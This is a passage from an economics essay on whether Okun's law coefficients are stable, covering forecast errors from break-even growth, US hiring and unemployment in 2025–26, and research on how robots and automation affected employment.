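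Gordon's explanation is that employers came to treat workers as disposable. Unions and the minimum wage had weakened, imports and low-skilled immigration had increased competition for jobs, and executives paid in stock options had more reason to protect profits by cutting staff. He cites Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, who found that the industries whose profits fell most between 1997 and 2002 also had the largest job losses and productivity gains. That supports his account of one recession, but it doesn't show that workers' loss of bargaining power changed the response over the whole period.

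Jordi Galí and Thijs van Rens suggest a simpler reason in *The Vanishing Procyclicality of Labour Productivity* (2021). If hiring and firing become easier, firms have less need to vary how hard their existing staff work, so employment varies more and productivity follows output less closely.

The mix of industries may also affect the coefficient. Brookings' *Okun's Law Says We're Growing Well Below Our Economic Potential* links the fall in the ratio from 3 to about 2 partly to manufacturing's shrinking share of employment. Manufacturing has high output per worker and loses a disproportionate share of jobs in recessions, so those losses lower average productivity even if no firm becomes less productive.

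Okun's figures suggest that the shift between sectors is too small to explain a fall of a full point in the ratio. He calculated that a 2.1 percent increase in hours would raise output by 2.5 percent if all the extra hours went to private business outside farming, where productivity was 20 percent above average. Dividing industries more finely raised the estimate to 2.6 percent. Removing the shift would therefore lower the ratio by about 0.5, unless the decline of manufacturing also changed how much labour firms hoard.

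A slow return of jobs after a recession is poor evidence that Okun's coefficient has changed. Supporters of the hoarding explanation often cite the jobless recoveries after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. Employment kept falling for 15 months after output began to recover in 1991, and for 19 months after the 2001 recession. But Ball and colleagues argue that these recoveries were jobless mainly because output grew slowly. From 2009 to 2011, output was on average 10.8 percent below its pre-recession trend and unemployment was 4.4 points above its long-run rate, which gives a coefficient of −0.41, the same as their estimate for the whole post-war period.

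### Long expansions and a calmer economy

From 1984 until the financial crisis, US output was unusually steady and expansions were long. Knotek links this change to the weaker same-quarter response of unemployment that he found in data up to 2007. Unemployment responds less within the quarter during expansions, so longer expansions can shrink the average slope even if firms behave as before in each phase of the cycle.

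Suppose the slope is −0.17 in expansions, as Owyang and Sekhposyan estimate, and −0.40 in recessions. A single regression covering both averages the two slopes, weighting each roughly by its share of the variation in growth. If recessions contribute half of that variation, the combined slope is about −0.29. If they contribute a fifth, it is about −0.22.

This would also explain why the estimated slope grew again once the data included the 2007–09 recession. In *On the Determinants of the Okun's Law*, Furceri, Jalles and Loungani (2019) let the slope for each of 85 countries change gradually between 1978 and 2014, and also found that unemployment responded more strongly to output in recessions.

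### Employment protection and temporary contracts

Ball and colleagues compared 20 countries and found no statistically significant relationship between Okun's coefficient and the OECD's index of employment protection. Stricter protection should bring the coefficient closer to zero, because firms have more reason to keep staff through a slump when dismissal is expensive, but the estimated relationship had the opposite sign.

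One reason is that the index doesn't capture everything that affects firms' decisions. Spain scores fairly high on it, but reforms in the 1980s made it easier to hire people on fixed-term contracts without the usual protection. These contracts covered about a third of Spanish employees in the 1990s and 2000s, and employers often ignored the legal limits on them. The index also leaves out Japan's tradition of lifetime employment, because employers follow it by choice. Switzerland has a small slope because many of its workers are migrants who leave when jobs disappear, so the labour force shrinks along with employment.

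Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Furceri and colleagues find that unemployment became more responsive within countries when governments deregulated their labour and product markets. But Ball and colleagues find that the average slope in their 20 countries became smaller after the mid-1990s. If deregulation did increase the slope, something else must have reduced it by more.

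Another result from the 85 countries is also a reason for caution. Furceri and colleagues expected public employment to weaken the response, because government jobs are secure, but the response was stronger in countries with more public employment. These countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to separate from the effect of public employment.

Policy can also affect the coefficient through working hours. During the 2008–09 recession, Germany subsidised employers who shortened the working week instead of dismissing staff. Ball and colleagues calculate from the country's earlier experience that unemployment should have risen by 2.2 percentage points, but it fell by 0.3.

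### A change in the slope or in break-even growth?

The causes discussed so far change how strongly unemployment responds to output. Other causes change break-even growth but not the slope, so they change the constant a in the difference form of Okun's law.

In terms of the components of output, break-even growth is the combined growth of all of them except the employment rate. Suppose output per hour grows by 1.5 percent a year and the population by 1 percent, with the other two constant. Break-even growth is then 2.5 percent. With a slope of −0.4, the annual equation is:

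change in the unemployment rate = 1.0 − 0.4 × output growth

If output per hour starts to grow by 2.5 percent a year, break-even growth rises to 3.5 percent and the constant to 1.4, but the slope stays at −0.4. Unemployment now rises by 0.4 points a year when output grows by 2.5 percent, the rate that used to keep it steady. If demand grows fast enough to raise output growth to 3.5 percent, unemployment stays the same.

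A forecaster using the old equation would expect unemployment to fall by 0.4 points a year at 3.5 percent growth. After five years the forecast would be 2 points too low, even though the slope was right. The same calculation gives the Goldman Sachs rule for technology if the slope is −0.3 and output growth does not increase.

A lasting change in productivity growth shifts break-even growth in Okun's law, while a change in how far productivity falls in recessions alters the slope. In 1974 output per hour fell unusually far. A forecaster could not have known at the time whether firms were hoarding labour or the productivity trend had slowed, and the two explanations implied different paths for unemployment.

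Demographic change also acts mainly on the constant. Around 1970, officials projected that the US labour force would grow by 1.54 percent a year, but it grew by about 2 percent until mid-1974, partly because more teenagers looked for work. This difference alone would raise break-even growth by almost half a percentage point.

A younger workforce also raises the natural rate, because young people are unemployed more often. Perry (1977) describes how the Council of Economic Advisers revised its benchmark for full employment to allow for more young workers and a smaller share of adult men. The benchmark had reached 4.9 percent unemployment by 1976, compared with Okun's original 4 percent.

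While the natural rate is rising, break-even growth is higher than potential growth. Subtracting last year's gap equation from this year's, without assuming a constant natural rate, gives:

a = change in the natural rate − b × potential growth

If the natural rate rises by 0.1 points a year and b is −0.4, output has to grow 0.25 points faster than potential output to keep unemployment constant. Once the natural rate stops rising, output only has to grow as fast as potential output.

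Demographic change could also affect the coefficient. Okun found that women and teenagers had the largest proportional gains in employment when the economy was strong. Many of them joined the labour force only when jobs were easy to find. When people join and leave the labour force in this way, employment varies more than unemployment does.

### The Lucas critique

The Okun coefficient, like any reduced-form estimate, is stable only if the adjustments behind it keep the same proportions or changes in them happen to cancel out. In *Okun's Law Revisited*, Altig, Fitzgerald and Rupert attribute the strong link between unemployment and output to unemployment moving together with the other factors behind output growth. A good fit to past data therefore doesn't guarantee that the link will last if one of those factors starts to behave differently. The same is true of an elasticity fitted to past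 automation, which combines displacement and reinstatement in one number.

Robert Lucas made a related argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People decide how much to hire, work and invest partly based on the policies they expect. Coefficients fitted to past data reflect those decisions, so they can change when a new policy leads people to decide differently. An equation that forecast well under the old policy may therefore forecast the effects of the new one poorly.

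The critique applies most directly when a government tries to exploit a fitted relation, for example by accepting higher inflation because it has accompanied lower unemployment in the past. Governments don't normally try to change the Okun slope. When they stimulate demand, they expect firms to respond by hiring, and the slope already measures that response.

Policy can still change the slope as a side effect. Germany's subsidies and Spain's contract reforms both changed employers' incentives to keep or dismiss staff. A central bank that reliably kept recessions short could do the same. Firms may have kept workers in early 1974 because they expected a brief slump. If so, firms that trusted the central bank to keep recessions short might keep workers in every recession, which would shrink the slope.

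Splitting the coefficient into its components solves only part of this problem. *The stability of the relationship between employment and growth and Okun's law* (1981), a study of the French economy, derives Okun's law from a model with three parameters for how firms adjust hours and productivity and how households adjust their labor force participation. Estimating the parameters separately can show which one has changed. But each depends on expectations and costs, so a new policy could change the parameters too. To predict the policy's effect, an economist would need to model the decisions firms and households make, taking into account the cost of dismissing a worker and later training a replacement.

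We also can't tell from Lucas's argument how large a change to expect. US monetary policy was very different before and after the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve brought down high inflation. Ball and colleagues estimate that the Okun slope differs by about a quarter between the two periods.

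## How far ahead does Okun's law forecast well?

An Okun slope that is off by 25% usually adds little error to a forecast for the next few quarters. An outdated estimate of break-even growth adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes. Economists often recommend using Okun's law only for short-run forecasts. This advice is sensible, but the main published tests can't confirm it because they only cover forecasts up to about two years ahead.

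Forecasters use Okun's law to convert a forecast of output growth into a forecast of unemployment, so any error in the growth forecast carries over.

### Tests up to two years ahead

Lancaster and Tulip (2015), in *Okun’s Law and Potential Output*, tested the law against the forecasts of Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia. Leaving out a small term for labour costs, their equation is:

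change in unemployment = α × previous quarter's change + β × (output growth − break-even growth)

Output growth is the annualised rate over two quarters. The α term allows changes in unemployment to carry over from one quarter to the next. One version of the model keeps all the coefficients constant, while the other keeps β constant but lets α and break-even growth change over time. The second version estimates them with a Kalman filter, which revises the estimates each quarter according to the size of the latest forecast error.

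For each quarter from 2000 to early 2015, Lancaster and Tulip estimated both versions on earlier data, then used the bank's growth forecasts from the time to forecast unemployment for that quarter and the next six. By root mean squared error, a standard measure of the typical size of errors, both versions were about as accurate as the bank's staff forecasts at every horizon, though they had only a few coefficients and the staff had far more information.

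The forecasts differed more in their bias. Unemployment averaged 0.22 percentage points lower than the bank's staff had forecast a year earlier. Their growth forecasts were too high over the same period, which should have made their unemployment forecasts too low. Lancaster and Tulip suggest the staff were using an outdated figure for break-even growth. The constant version was also noticeably biased, while the version with changing coefficients had no significant bias.

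The estimates of break-even growth support this explanation. In the constant version, break-even growth is 3.7 percent a year from 1960 to 2015. In the other version, it falls from about 5 percent in the 1970s to 2.9 percent in 2015. Given the constant version's long-run slope of −0.27, using 3.7 percent when the true figure is 2.9 percent makes the unemployment forecast about 0.2 percentage points too high after a year, which is close to the bank's actual bias.

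A constant bias of 0.2 points a year hardly affects the root mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy. If a forecaster's other errors are typically 0.5 points, the bias raises it only to 0.54. Two forecasts can therefore look equally good in a one-year test even though one of them would be a full point further off after five years.

Letting the coefficients change over time did not improve the forecasts in the 1990s. Break-even growth was falling, and the filter lowers its estimate of that rate only after unemployment has repeatedly come in below the forecast. The bank's forecasts were more accurate and less biased in that decade.

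Lancaster and Tulip stopped at six quarters because they had few longer forecasts, and the global financial crisis dominated those. Other tests cover similar or shorter periods. The Cleveland Fed study of recent US data checks predictions for a single quarter, using actual output growth. It includes delayed effects, citing Knotek's 2007 finding that including them makes forecasts more accurate.

Ball, Jalles and Loungani (2015), in *Do forecasters believe in Okun's Law?*, tested whether professional forecasts obey the law, using Consensus Economics surveys of economists' forecasts for the current and following calendar year. Economists who predicted faster growth also predicted a larger fall in unemployment, by about as much as the actual data imply. When they revised growth forecasts up, they tended to revise unemployment forecasts down. This shows that the forecasts are consistent with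 each other, but not that they are accurate, since forecasters who all used the same outdated break-even rate would obey Okun's law perfectly and still get unemployment wrong.

### How errors build up

An error in the slope and an error in break-even growth accumulate differently. Let b be the true slope for a quarter's annualised growth and b̂ the forecaster's estimate. If the growth forecast is correct, the error in the unemployment forecast after h quarters is:

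forecast − actual = (b̂ − b) × S − b̂ × h × m

S is growth minus true break-even growth, summed over the h quarters, and m is the amount by which the forecaster overestimates break-even growth. The first term depends on how far output has moved relative to potential, while the second grows by the same amount every quarter regardless of output.

Suppose the true slope is −0.1, equivalent to −0.4 for one percent more output, and true break-even growth is 2 percent a year. The table shows the size of the error, in percentage points of unemployment, from each mistake alone.

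| Mistake | Output growth | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 20 percent too small | 3 percent a year throughout | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Slope 20 percent too small | −2 percent for a year, then a full recovery to potential by year five | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Break-even growth 0.5 points too high | Any | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If the estimated slope is 20 percent too small, the forecast misses 20 percent of the actual change in unemployment. Unemployment rarely ends up more than a few points from where it started, so this error stays small except in a deep recession, and it disappears if output returns to potential. An error in the break-even growth rate, the rate at which unemployment holds steady, can keep growing as the forecast extends, and a recovery doesn't correct it.

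A break-even error is also hard to notice early on. In Lancaster and Tulip's constant version, the typical unexplained change in unemployment is about 0.25 points a quarter. If these changes are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of time, to 0.5 points after four quarters and 1.1 after twenty. The break-even error in the table is a fifth of this total after one quarter, but almost equal to it after twenty.

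Break-even growth is hard to measure precisely. Lancaster and Tulip's estimate for 2015 has a standard error of 0.8 points. With their long-run slope of −0.35, an error of that size would make an unemployment forecast wrong by 1.4 points after five years, even if the forecaster knew the slope and future growth exactly. A tendency for unemployment to return to a normal level would limit the error, but they found no significant evidence of one.

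Michael Clements and David Hendry make a similar argument about economic forecasting in general in *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), where they identify shifts in averages as the main cause of systematic forecast failure. A wrong slope causes errors only when the variable it multiplies is away from its average, and those errors tend to cancel out over time. When an average shifts, every forecast misses in the same direction until the forecaster notices.

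In Knotek's example from 2003–07, US output was growing at about 3 percent a year. Coefficients estimated from the whole post-war period implied that unemployment would rise, while those from his latest 13-year window implied that it would fall. Unemployment fell from about 6 percent to about 4.5 percent.

The smaller slope in the latest window cannot explain why one forecast was for unemployment to rise and the other for it to fall, because a smaller slope alone would only have made the rise smaller. Break-even growth must therefore have been above 3 percent in the full sample and below 3 percent in the latest window.

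A forecaster who updates the slope must also update the constant. With a slope of −0.07 and break-even growth of 3.4 percent, the constant in the difference form is 0.24. Changing the slope to −0.04 but keeping that constant would raise break-even growth to 6 percent (0.24/0.04), and the equation would then predict rising unemployment in almost every year.

### How much past data to use

One response to a shift is to estimate the equation on recent data only. This removes outdated observations but leaves fewer to average over.

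Suppose the forecaster knows that the slope is −0.1, and random errors are typically 0.25 points a quarter. The standard error of break-even growth estimated from n quarters is then 0.25/(0.1 × √n). Forty years of data give a standard error of 0.2 points, and ten years give 0.4.

If break-even growth fell by one point ten years ago, three quarters of the forty-year sample predates the fall, so its estimate is about 0.75 points too high on average. With sampling error included, its typical error is 0.78 points (√(0.75² + 0.2²)), almost twice the short window's 0.4. If break-even growth fell by only 0.2 points, the long sample is better, with a typical error of 0.25. The two are equally accurate when the fall is a little under half a point.

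In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann show that including some data from before a break can improve forecasts even when the forecaster knows the date of the break. In practice the date is uncertain, and forecasters have to choose how much past data to use before they know how large the shift was.

In the decade to 2015, a model estimated on the previous 10 or 20 years of data would have forecast Australian unemployment about as well as the Kalman filter did. Lancaster and Tulip still advise against relying on such a model. The estimation window that works best in one period may work poorly in the next, and with a short window, a few unusual quarters can change every coefficient, including those that have been stable for decades.

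Lancaster and Tulip estimated Okun's law for Australia separately for 1960–78, 1979–96 and 1997–2015, and found a similar short-run response in each period. A one-point fall in the output gap raised unemployment by about a quarter of a percentage point within six months. The long-run response varied more because changes in unemployment had become more persistent. These results favour estimating the short-run response from the whole sample while letting break-even growth change.

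It is hard to tell which coefficients will stay stable. Barbara Rossi's survey *Advances in Forecasting under Instability* (2013) finds that a good fit to past data often doesn't lead to good forecasts, because the relations between economic variables change over time.

### Growth without hiring in the United States, 2025–26

Recent US figures offer a test of how quickly break-even growth can shift. Output grew by 2.0 percent in 2025, but employers added only 116,000 jobs all year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Slow Hiring Amid Resilient GDP Creates Mixed Signals for Workers’ Compensation* (2026). Before the pandemic, they had added more than 190,000 in an average month. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output then grew at an annualised 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third.

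Hiring was still weak in November 2026, when employers cut 6,000 jobs although economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment, which rose from 4 percent to about 4.5 percent during 2025, had fallen back to 4.0 percent by that month (Wolfers, *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, 2026).

With the 1948–2011 break-even growth rate of 3.4 percent a year and a slope of −0.4, growth of 2.0 percent in 2025 implies that unemployment would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. The actual rise was close to that, so a forecaster who checked the old break-even rate at the end of 2025 would have found little wrong with it.

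The old break-even growth figure of 3.4 percent does worse over the longer period. Growth averaged roughly 2.4 percent a year from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The same calculation implies that unemployment would rise by 0.7 percentage points over those seven quarters, but it ended where it began. When unemployment is unchanged over a period, average growth is an estimate of break-even growth, so the new figure is probably nearer 2.4 percent than 3.4. This estimate is rough because the strong third quarter may not yet have had its full effect on unemployment.

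In this episode, productivity growth let firms produce more without hiring, which by itself would have raised unemployment. Unemployment stayed low because the number of people looking for work had stopped growing.

The Cleveland Fed estimates that productivity, measured as output per hour, grew an average of 2.3 percent a year over the 25 quarters to late 2025, close to the long-term average of 2.2 percent. That was well above the rate of the mid- to late 2010s. Data revisions are unlikely to erase the increase, because statisticians have revised down only about a tenth of past estimates of this average. Oxford Economics, in forecasts reported by Fortune (2026), expects AI to contribute more to productivity later in the decade.

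The labour force changed much more. Wolfers notes that it once grew by 2 percent a year, slowed to about half a percent as baby boomers retired, and has been shrinking since January 2025. Murray and Vidangos (2026) point out in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* that with almost no growth in the labour force, all growth in potential output must come from productivity. Adding productivity growth of 2.3 percent to labour force growth of about zero gives break-even growth of about 2.3 percent, close to the estimate from unemployment.

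In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Federal Reserve economists Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou tried to separate the effects of immigration and participation. They estimate that break-even job growth, the number of jobs employers must add each month to keep unemployment constant, fell from a peak of about 250,000 in 2023 to about −3,000 in late 2025. If the share of people in the labour force had stayed constant, break-even growth would have fallen from 160,000 to 30,000. Population change and lower participation therefore each account for about half of the decline.

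Immigration was the main reason population growth changed. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country than arrived in 2025, about 50 percent more than the Congressional Budget Office had projected. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026) finds that total net migration was also negative in 2025 and will probably stay negative in 2026.

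A decline of about 250,000 jobs a month is 3 million a year, or nearly 2 percent of US payroll jobs. If productivity growth and working hours don't change, break-even output growth also falls by nearly 2 percentage points. With an Okun slope of −0.4, a forecaster who kept using the 2023 figure would overestimate the unemployment rate by about 0.75 percentage points after one year.

The half due to participation is harder to interpret. Cheremukhin and colleagues use a rolling average of the participation rate and acknowledge that it is hard to tell in real time whether people are leaving the labour force because the economy is weak. If workers leave because they can't find jobs, this method lowers the break-even number, so weak hiring can look normal. In that case, their figure of 30,000, which holds participation constant, is the better guide to how many jobs the economy needs.

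*Breakeven Employment Growth* (Bick, 2026) puts breakeven growth for 2026 at between 15,000 and 87,000 jobs a month. The range is wide mainly because immigration projections are uncertain. Over a year, the gap between the two figures is equivalent to about 0.5 percentage points of unemployment.

Better data may not arrive in time to help forecasters. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) recalculated break-even job growth using successive official population figures. The choice of figures made almost no difference in the 2010s, but after 2020 it changed the estimate by up to 66,000 jobs a month, because statisticians repeatedly raised their estimates of immigration.

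Even with good data, half a year is too short to show which break-even number is right. The San Francisco Fed's *Slow Job Growth in a Strong Economy* treats the second half of 2025 as a puzzle, because job growth averaged only 15,000 a month while estimates of the break-even number were typically between 70,000 and 90,000. But if the break-even number was 80,000 a month, the shortfall over six months was only about 390,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of the labour force. Unemployment rose by 0.2 points between April and December.

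The San Francisco Fed then expected the unemployment rate to stay near 4.4 percent for much of 2026 before gradually returning to 4 percent, but the rate was already at 4.0 percent by November.

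## What did past automation do to employment, and was the effect stable?

A forecaster who wants an elasticity for AI would probably start with industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. The International Federation of Robotics has figures on them by country and industry since 1993, so economists can compare places that installed many robots with places that installed few. Their results differ even on whether robots reduce employment. Some of the difference depends on whether the studies compare firms, regions or countries, and on which years they cover.

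### US local labour markets

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. To score each area's exposure to robots, they first calculated how many robots each of 19 industries had added per thousand workers, adjusting for the industry's growth. They then averaged these figures for each area, weighting each industry by its share of local jobs. An area where car factories employ many people gets a high score, even though the data don't include how many robots its own factories bought.

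Firms may buy robots because wages are rising or sales are falling, and either could reduce employment on its own. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1970 and the spread of robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. This method isolates the effect of robots only if nothing else affected the same industries on both continents at the same time. They controlled for several other possible causes, including Chinese imports, and found that the most exposed areas had not followed different trends from other areas before 1990.

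Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas that had no exposure. The employment loss was about six jobs per robot. Many of the lost jobs were outside factories. In one version of the estimate, manufacturing accounts for 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall, and most of the rest is in shops, construction and personal services, which had depended on local workers spending their wages.

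The figures that people quote most often, 0.2 points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages, are Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the whole country. They are smaller because robots in one area can benefit people elsewhere. A car factory in Detroit that installs robots makes cars cheaper in Arizona and pays profits to shareholders in every state. A comparison of regions cannot detect such gains:

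change in a region's employment = national effect + β × local exposure

The regression estimates β, while the national effect ends up in the constant with everything else that affected the whole country in those years. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between regions to estimate the national effect, and their two figures imply a gain of about 0.19 points, half the local loss. The model assumes that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30 percent and that one robot does the work of three people. Reasonable changes to these assumptions barely change the result, but Acemoglu and Restrepo still advise more caution about the national figure than about the local one. An earlier working-paper version gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points.

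Even with an agreed figure, a forecaster would have to decide whether to assume a constant effect for each added robot or for each proportional increase in robots. The number of US robots roughly quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, adding one robot per thousand workers, so the loss of 0.2 points fits either assumption. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a constant effect per robot when they consider a scenario in which the world's robot stock quadruples again by 2025. That would add 5.25 robots per thousand US workers, for a loss of about 1 point. With a constant elasticity, the loss would be only about another 0.2 points. The data cover only one quadrupling, so they fit both assumptions equally well, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of five. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that employment may respond differently once robots are widespread.

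### Other countries and individual firms

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, though the share of low-skilled workers shrank.

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, but new service jobs there made up for all the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Using a method similar to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or some 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. Workers already in exposed factories were more likely than others to keep their jobs, and the decline came from factories hiring fewer young people.

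Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer one reason why the two countries differ. Replacing a worker saves more money when workers are scarce and expensive, as they are in countries with ageing workforces such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. The larger saving lowers prices or raises incomes by more, which creates more work elsewhere. If they are right, an estimate from one country may not apply to another, even for the same machine in the same decade.

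Studies of individual firms mostly find that employment rises at those that adopt robots. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, covers about 55,000 French manufacturers and finds that the 598 that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 took on more workers. *Robots and Workers* (2025), by Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, tracks Dutch firms from 2009 to 2020, using import records to identify robot buyers. Compared with similar firms, adopters produced roughly 15 percent more and employed 4 percent more people, while labour's share of their value added fell by about 5 percentage points. Economists have found the same pattern in Spain, Canada and Denmark.

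| Study | What it compares | Period | Effect of robots on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US local areas | 1990–2007 | −0.39 points per robot per thousand workers |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | The whole United States, partly modelled | 1990–2007 | −0.2 points per robot per thousand workers |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries | 1993–2007 | No significant change in the total |
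| Dauth and co-authors | German local areas | 1994–2014 | Fewer factory jobs, no loss in total |
| *Competing with Robots* | French firms | 2010–15 | Adopters grow, their industries shrink |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Dutch firms | 2009–20 | +4 percent at adopters, losses at competitors |

*Will Robot Replace Workers?* (2024), a meta-analysis by Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic, pools several hundred estimates from 33 studies and finds an average effect on employment close to zero. This average is hard to use in a forecast because it combines gains at adopting firms with losses in exposed regions, and it would change if economists published more studies of firms and fewer of regions.

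The studies agree more on which workers lose. In the United States, the losses were concentrated among machinists, assemblers, welders and others in routine manual jobs. In the Netherlands, wages fell by 5.4 percent for workers whose tasks robots can do and rose by 3.4 percent for other workers at the same firms. About half of this reflects differences in the people adopting firms employ. When Acemoglu and colleagues follow the same individuals over time, the effects are about −1 and +1.5 percent. As an exception, Philippe Aghion and co-authors found gains for unskilled production workers in France, but they measured investment in equipment generally, including machines that don't automate any tasks.

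### Why firms can gain jobs while industries lose them

Firms that buy robots are usually more productive to begin with and often growing faster, so some of their extra hiring would have happened anyway. They also take business from competitors. If adopters employ a fifth of an industry's workers, about their share in French manufacturing, and increase employment by 4 percent while their rivals reduce it by 2 percent, the industry loses 0.8 percent of its jobs (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2). A study that compared the two groups would report that robots raised employment by 6 percent.

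A formula from Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows how much depends on customers. It applies to a workplace where software takes over a share of the tasks completely:

change in jobs = [−1 + (demand elasticity × pass-through − 1) × cost saving] × share of work automated

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Pass-through is the percentage by which the price falls when costs fall by one percent. The −1 at the start is displacement, and the rest is the effect of lower costs, which can add jobs in the tasks people still do.

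If a firm automates 10 percent of its work, saves 30 percent on that work and passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 3 percent. With a demand elasticity of 5, sales rise by 15 percent and jobs by 2 percent. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise by only 3 percent and the firm loses 10 percent of its jobs. The number of jobs stays the same at an elasticity of about 4.3. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume both values in their model of the US economy, using 5 between versions of a product from different areas and 1 between the products of different industries. Customers readily switch to a cheaper maker of the same product, but they don't buy many more cars when cars become slightly cheaper relative to furniture. Applying a formula for one workplace to a whole industry is only a rough approximation, but it explains how the same robots can add jobs at one firm and reduce them across the industry.

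The same paper studies an earlier generation of AI, using US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI hired less for non-AI jobs, mostly after 2014. But Tania Babina and co-authors found that firms investing in AI grew faster than others. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues think the results may differ because their study looked at workplaces where AI could do the tasks, while Babina and co-authors looked at firms that had actually invested in AI. Neither result shows what happened to total employment. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues detected no effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations, or on jobs across whole industries.

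### Did the effect of robots change over time?

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the US effect over four periods. Each figure is for one more robot per thousand workers in an area.

| Period | Share of population in work, percentage points | Hourly wages, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −1.13 |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 | −1.19 |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 | −1.60 |

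The largest employment effect is more than twice the smallest. Some of this difference is noise, since the standard errors are between 0.07 and 0.09 points, and the periods overlap. But extending the period to 2014 shrinks the effect on employment and enlarges the effect on wages from either starting year. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in exposed areas kept adjusting and that some of the lost jobs then came back. In that case, the underlying response may not have changed, and the estimate would depend on how long one waits before measuring it, as the Okun slope depends on how many earlier quarters of growth an economist includes.

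The effect of robots on productivity has fallen more clearly. In *Robots at work*, Almeida and Sequeira (2023) repeated Graetz and Michaels's analysis with 25 countries and data up to 2017. They ranked industries by the number of robots added per hour worked and estimated how much faster productivity grew at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. The gap was 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points for 1997–2007, depending on the method, and 1.3 to 2.8 points for 2008–17. When they excluded the hours of the self-employed, the fall was smaller, from 5.7–10.1 to 2.7–4.8 points.

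They found no sign that robots increased hours worked in either period. In the later one, robots still replaced labour but added much less to output. That is bad for employment, because higher output creates work in the tasks that robots can't do. In the formula above, it corresponds to a smaller cost saving with the same displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but don't make products much cheaper, such as automated customer service.

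Another possible explanation is that the original estimate was fragile. According to *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry-level Data*, Graetz and Michaels's results depend on comparing industries that use many robots with industries that use hardly any. Among heavy users alone, the effects disappear, although the productivity effect returns after controlling for the age and other characteristics of the workforce. The same analysis finds no effects for 2008–15. Graetz and Michaels also reported some evidence of diminishing returns to robot use in Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*. Diminishing returns would shrink the estimated effect as robots spread, even if nothing else changed.

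### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Robot studies begin in the 1990s, so they can't show whether automation affected jobs differently in earlier decades. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo use US industry data from 1947 on. They work with the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour, which combines wages and employment:

wage bill = value added × labour share

If labour's share of an industry's income falls by more than changes in wages and the cost of capital can explain, this is taken as evidence that machines have taken over tasks (displacement). If it rises by more than they can explain, this is taken as evidence that new tasks for people have appeared (reinstatement). The table gives the separate totals for displacement and reinstatement across the whole private economy, in percent per year.

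| Contribution to the wage bill per person | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net effect of changing tasks | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Actual growth of the wage bill per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

In the forty years before 1987, the displacement of labour by automation and its reinstatement in new tasks cancelled out almost exactly. After 1987 displacement was 46 percent faster and reinstatement 26 percent slower, and by 2017 the difference had lowered the demand for labour by about 10 percent. Manufacturing changed the most, with displacement of about 1.1 percent a year, or about 30 percent from 1987 to 2017.

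The figures estimate what is left after accounting for other explanations, so they include the effects of anything omitted. Moving labour-intensive work abroad looks like displacement, and greater market power for employers or sellers could too. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five years, the figures capture only the difference, so they probably understate both displacement and the creation of new tasks. The split at 1987 also coincides with a change in the industry data. But industries with more robots or more routine jobs had larger shifts against labour after 1987, and industries with many new job titles had shifts in its favour. Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculated that explaining the figures without any change in tasks would require productivity gains several times larger than those the United States has had since the Second World War.

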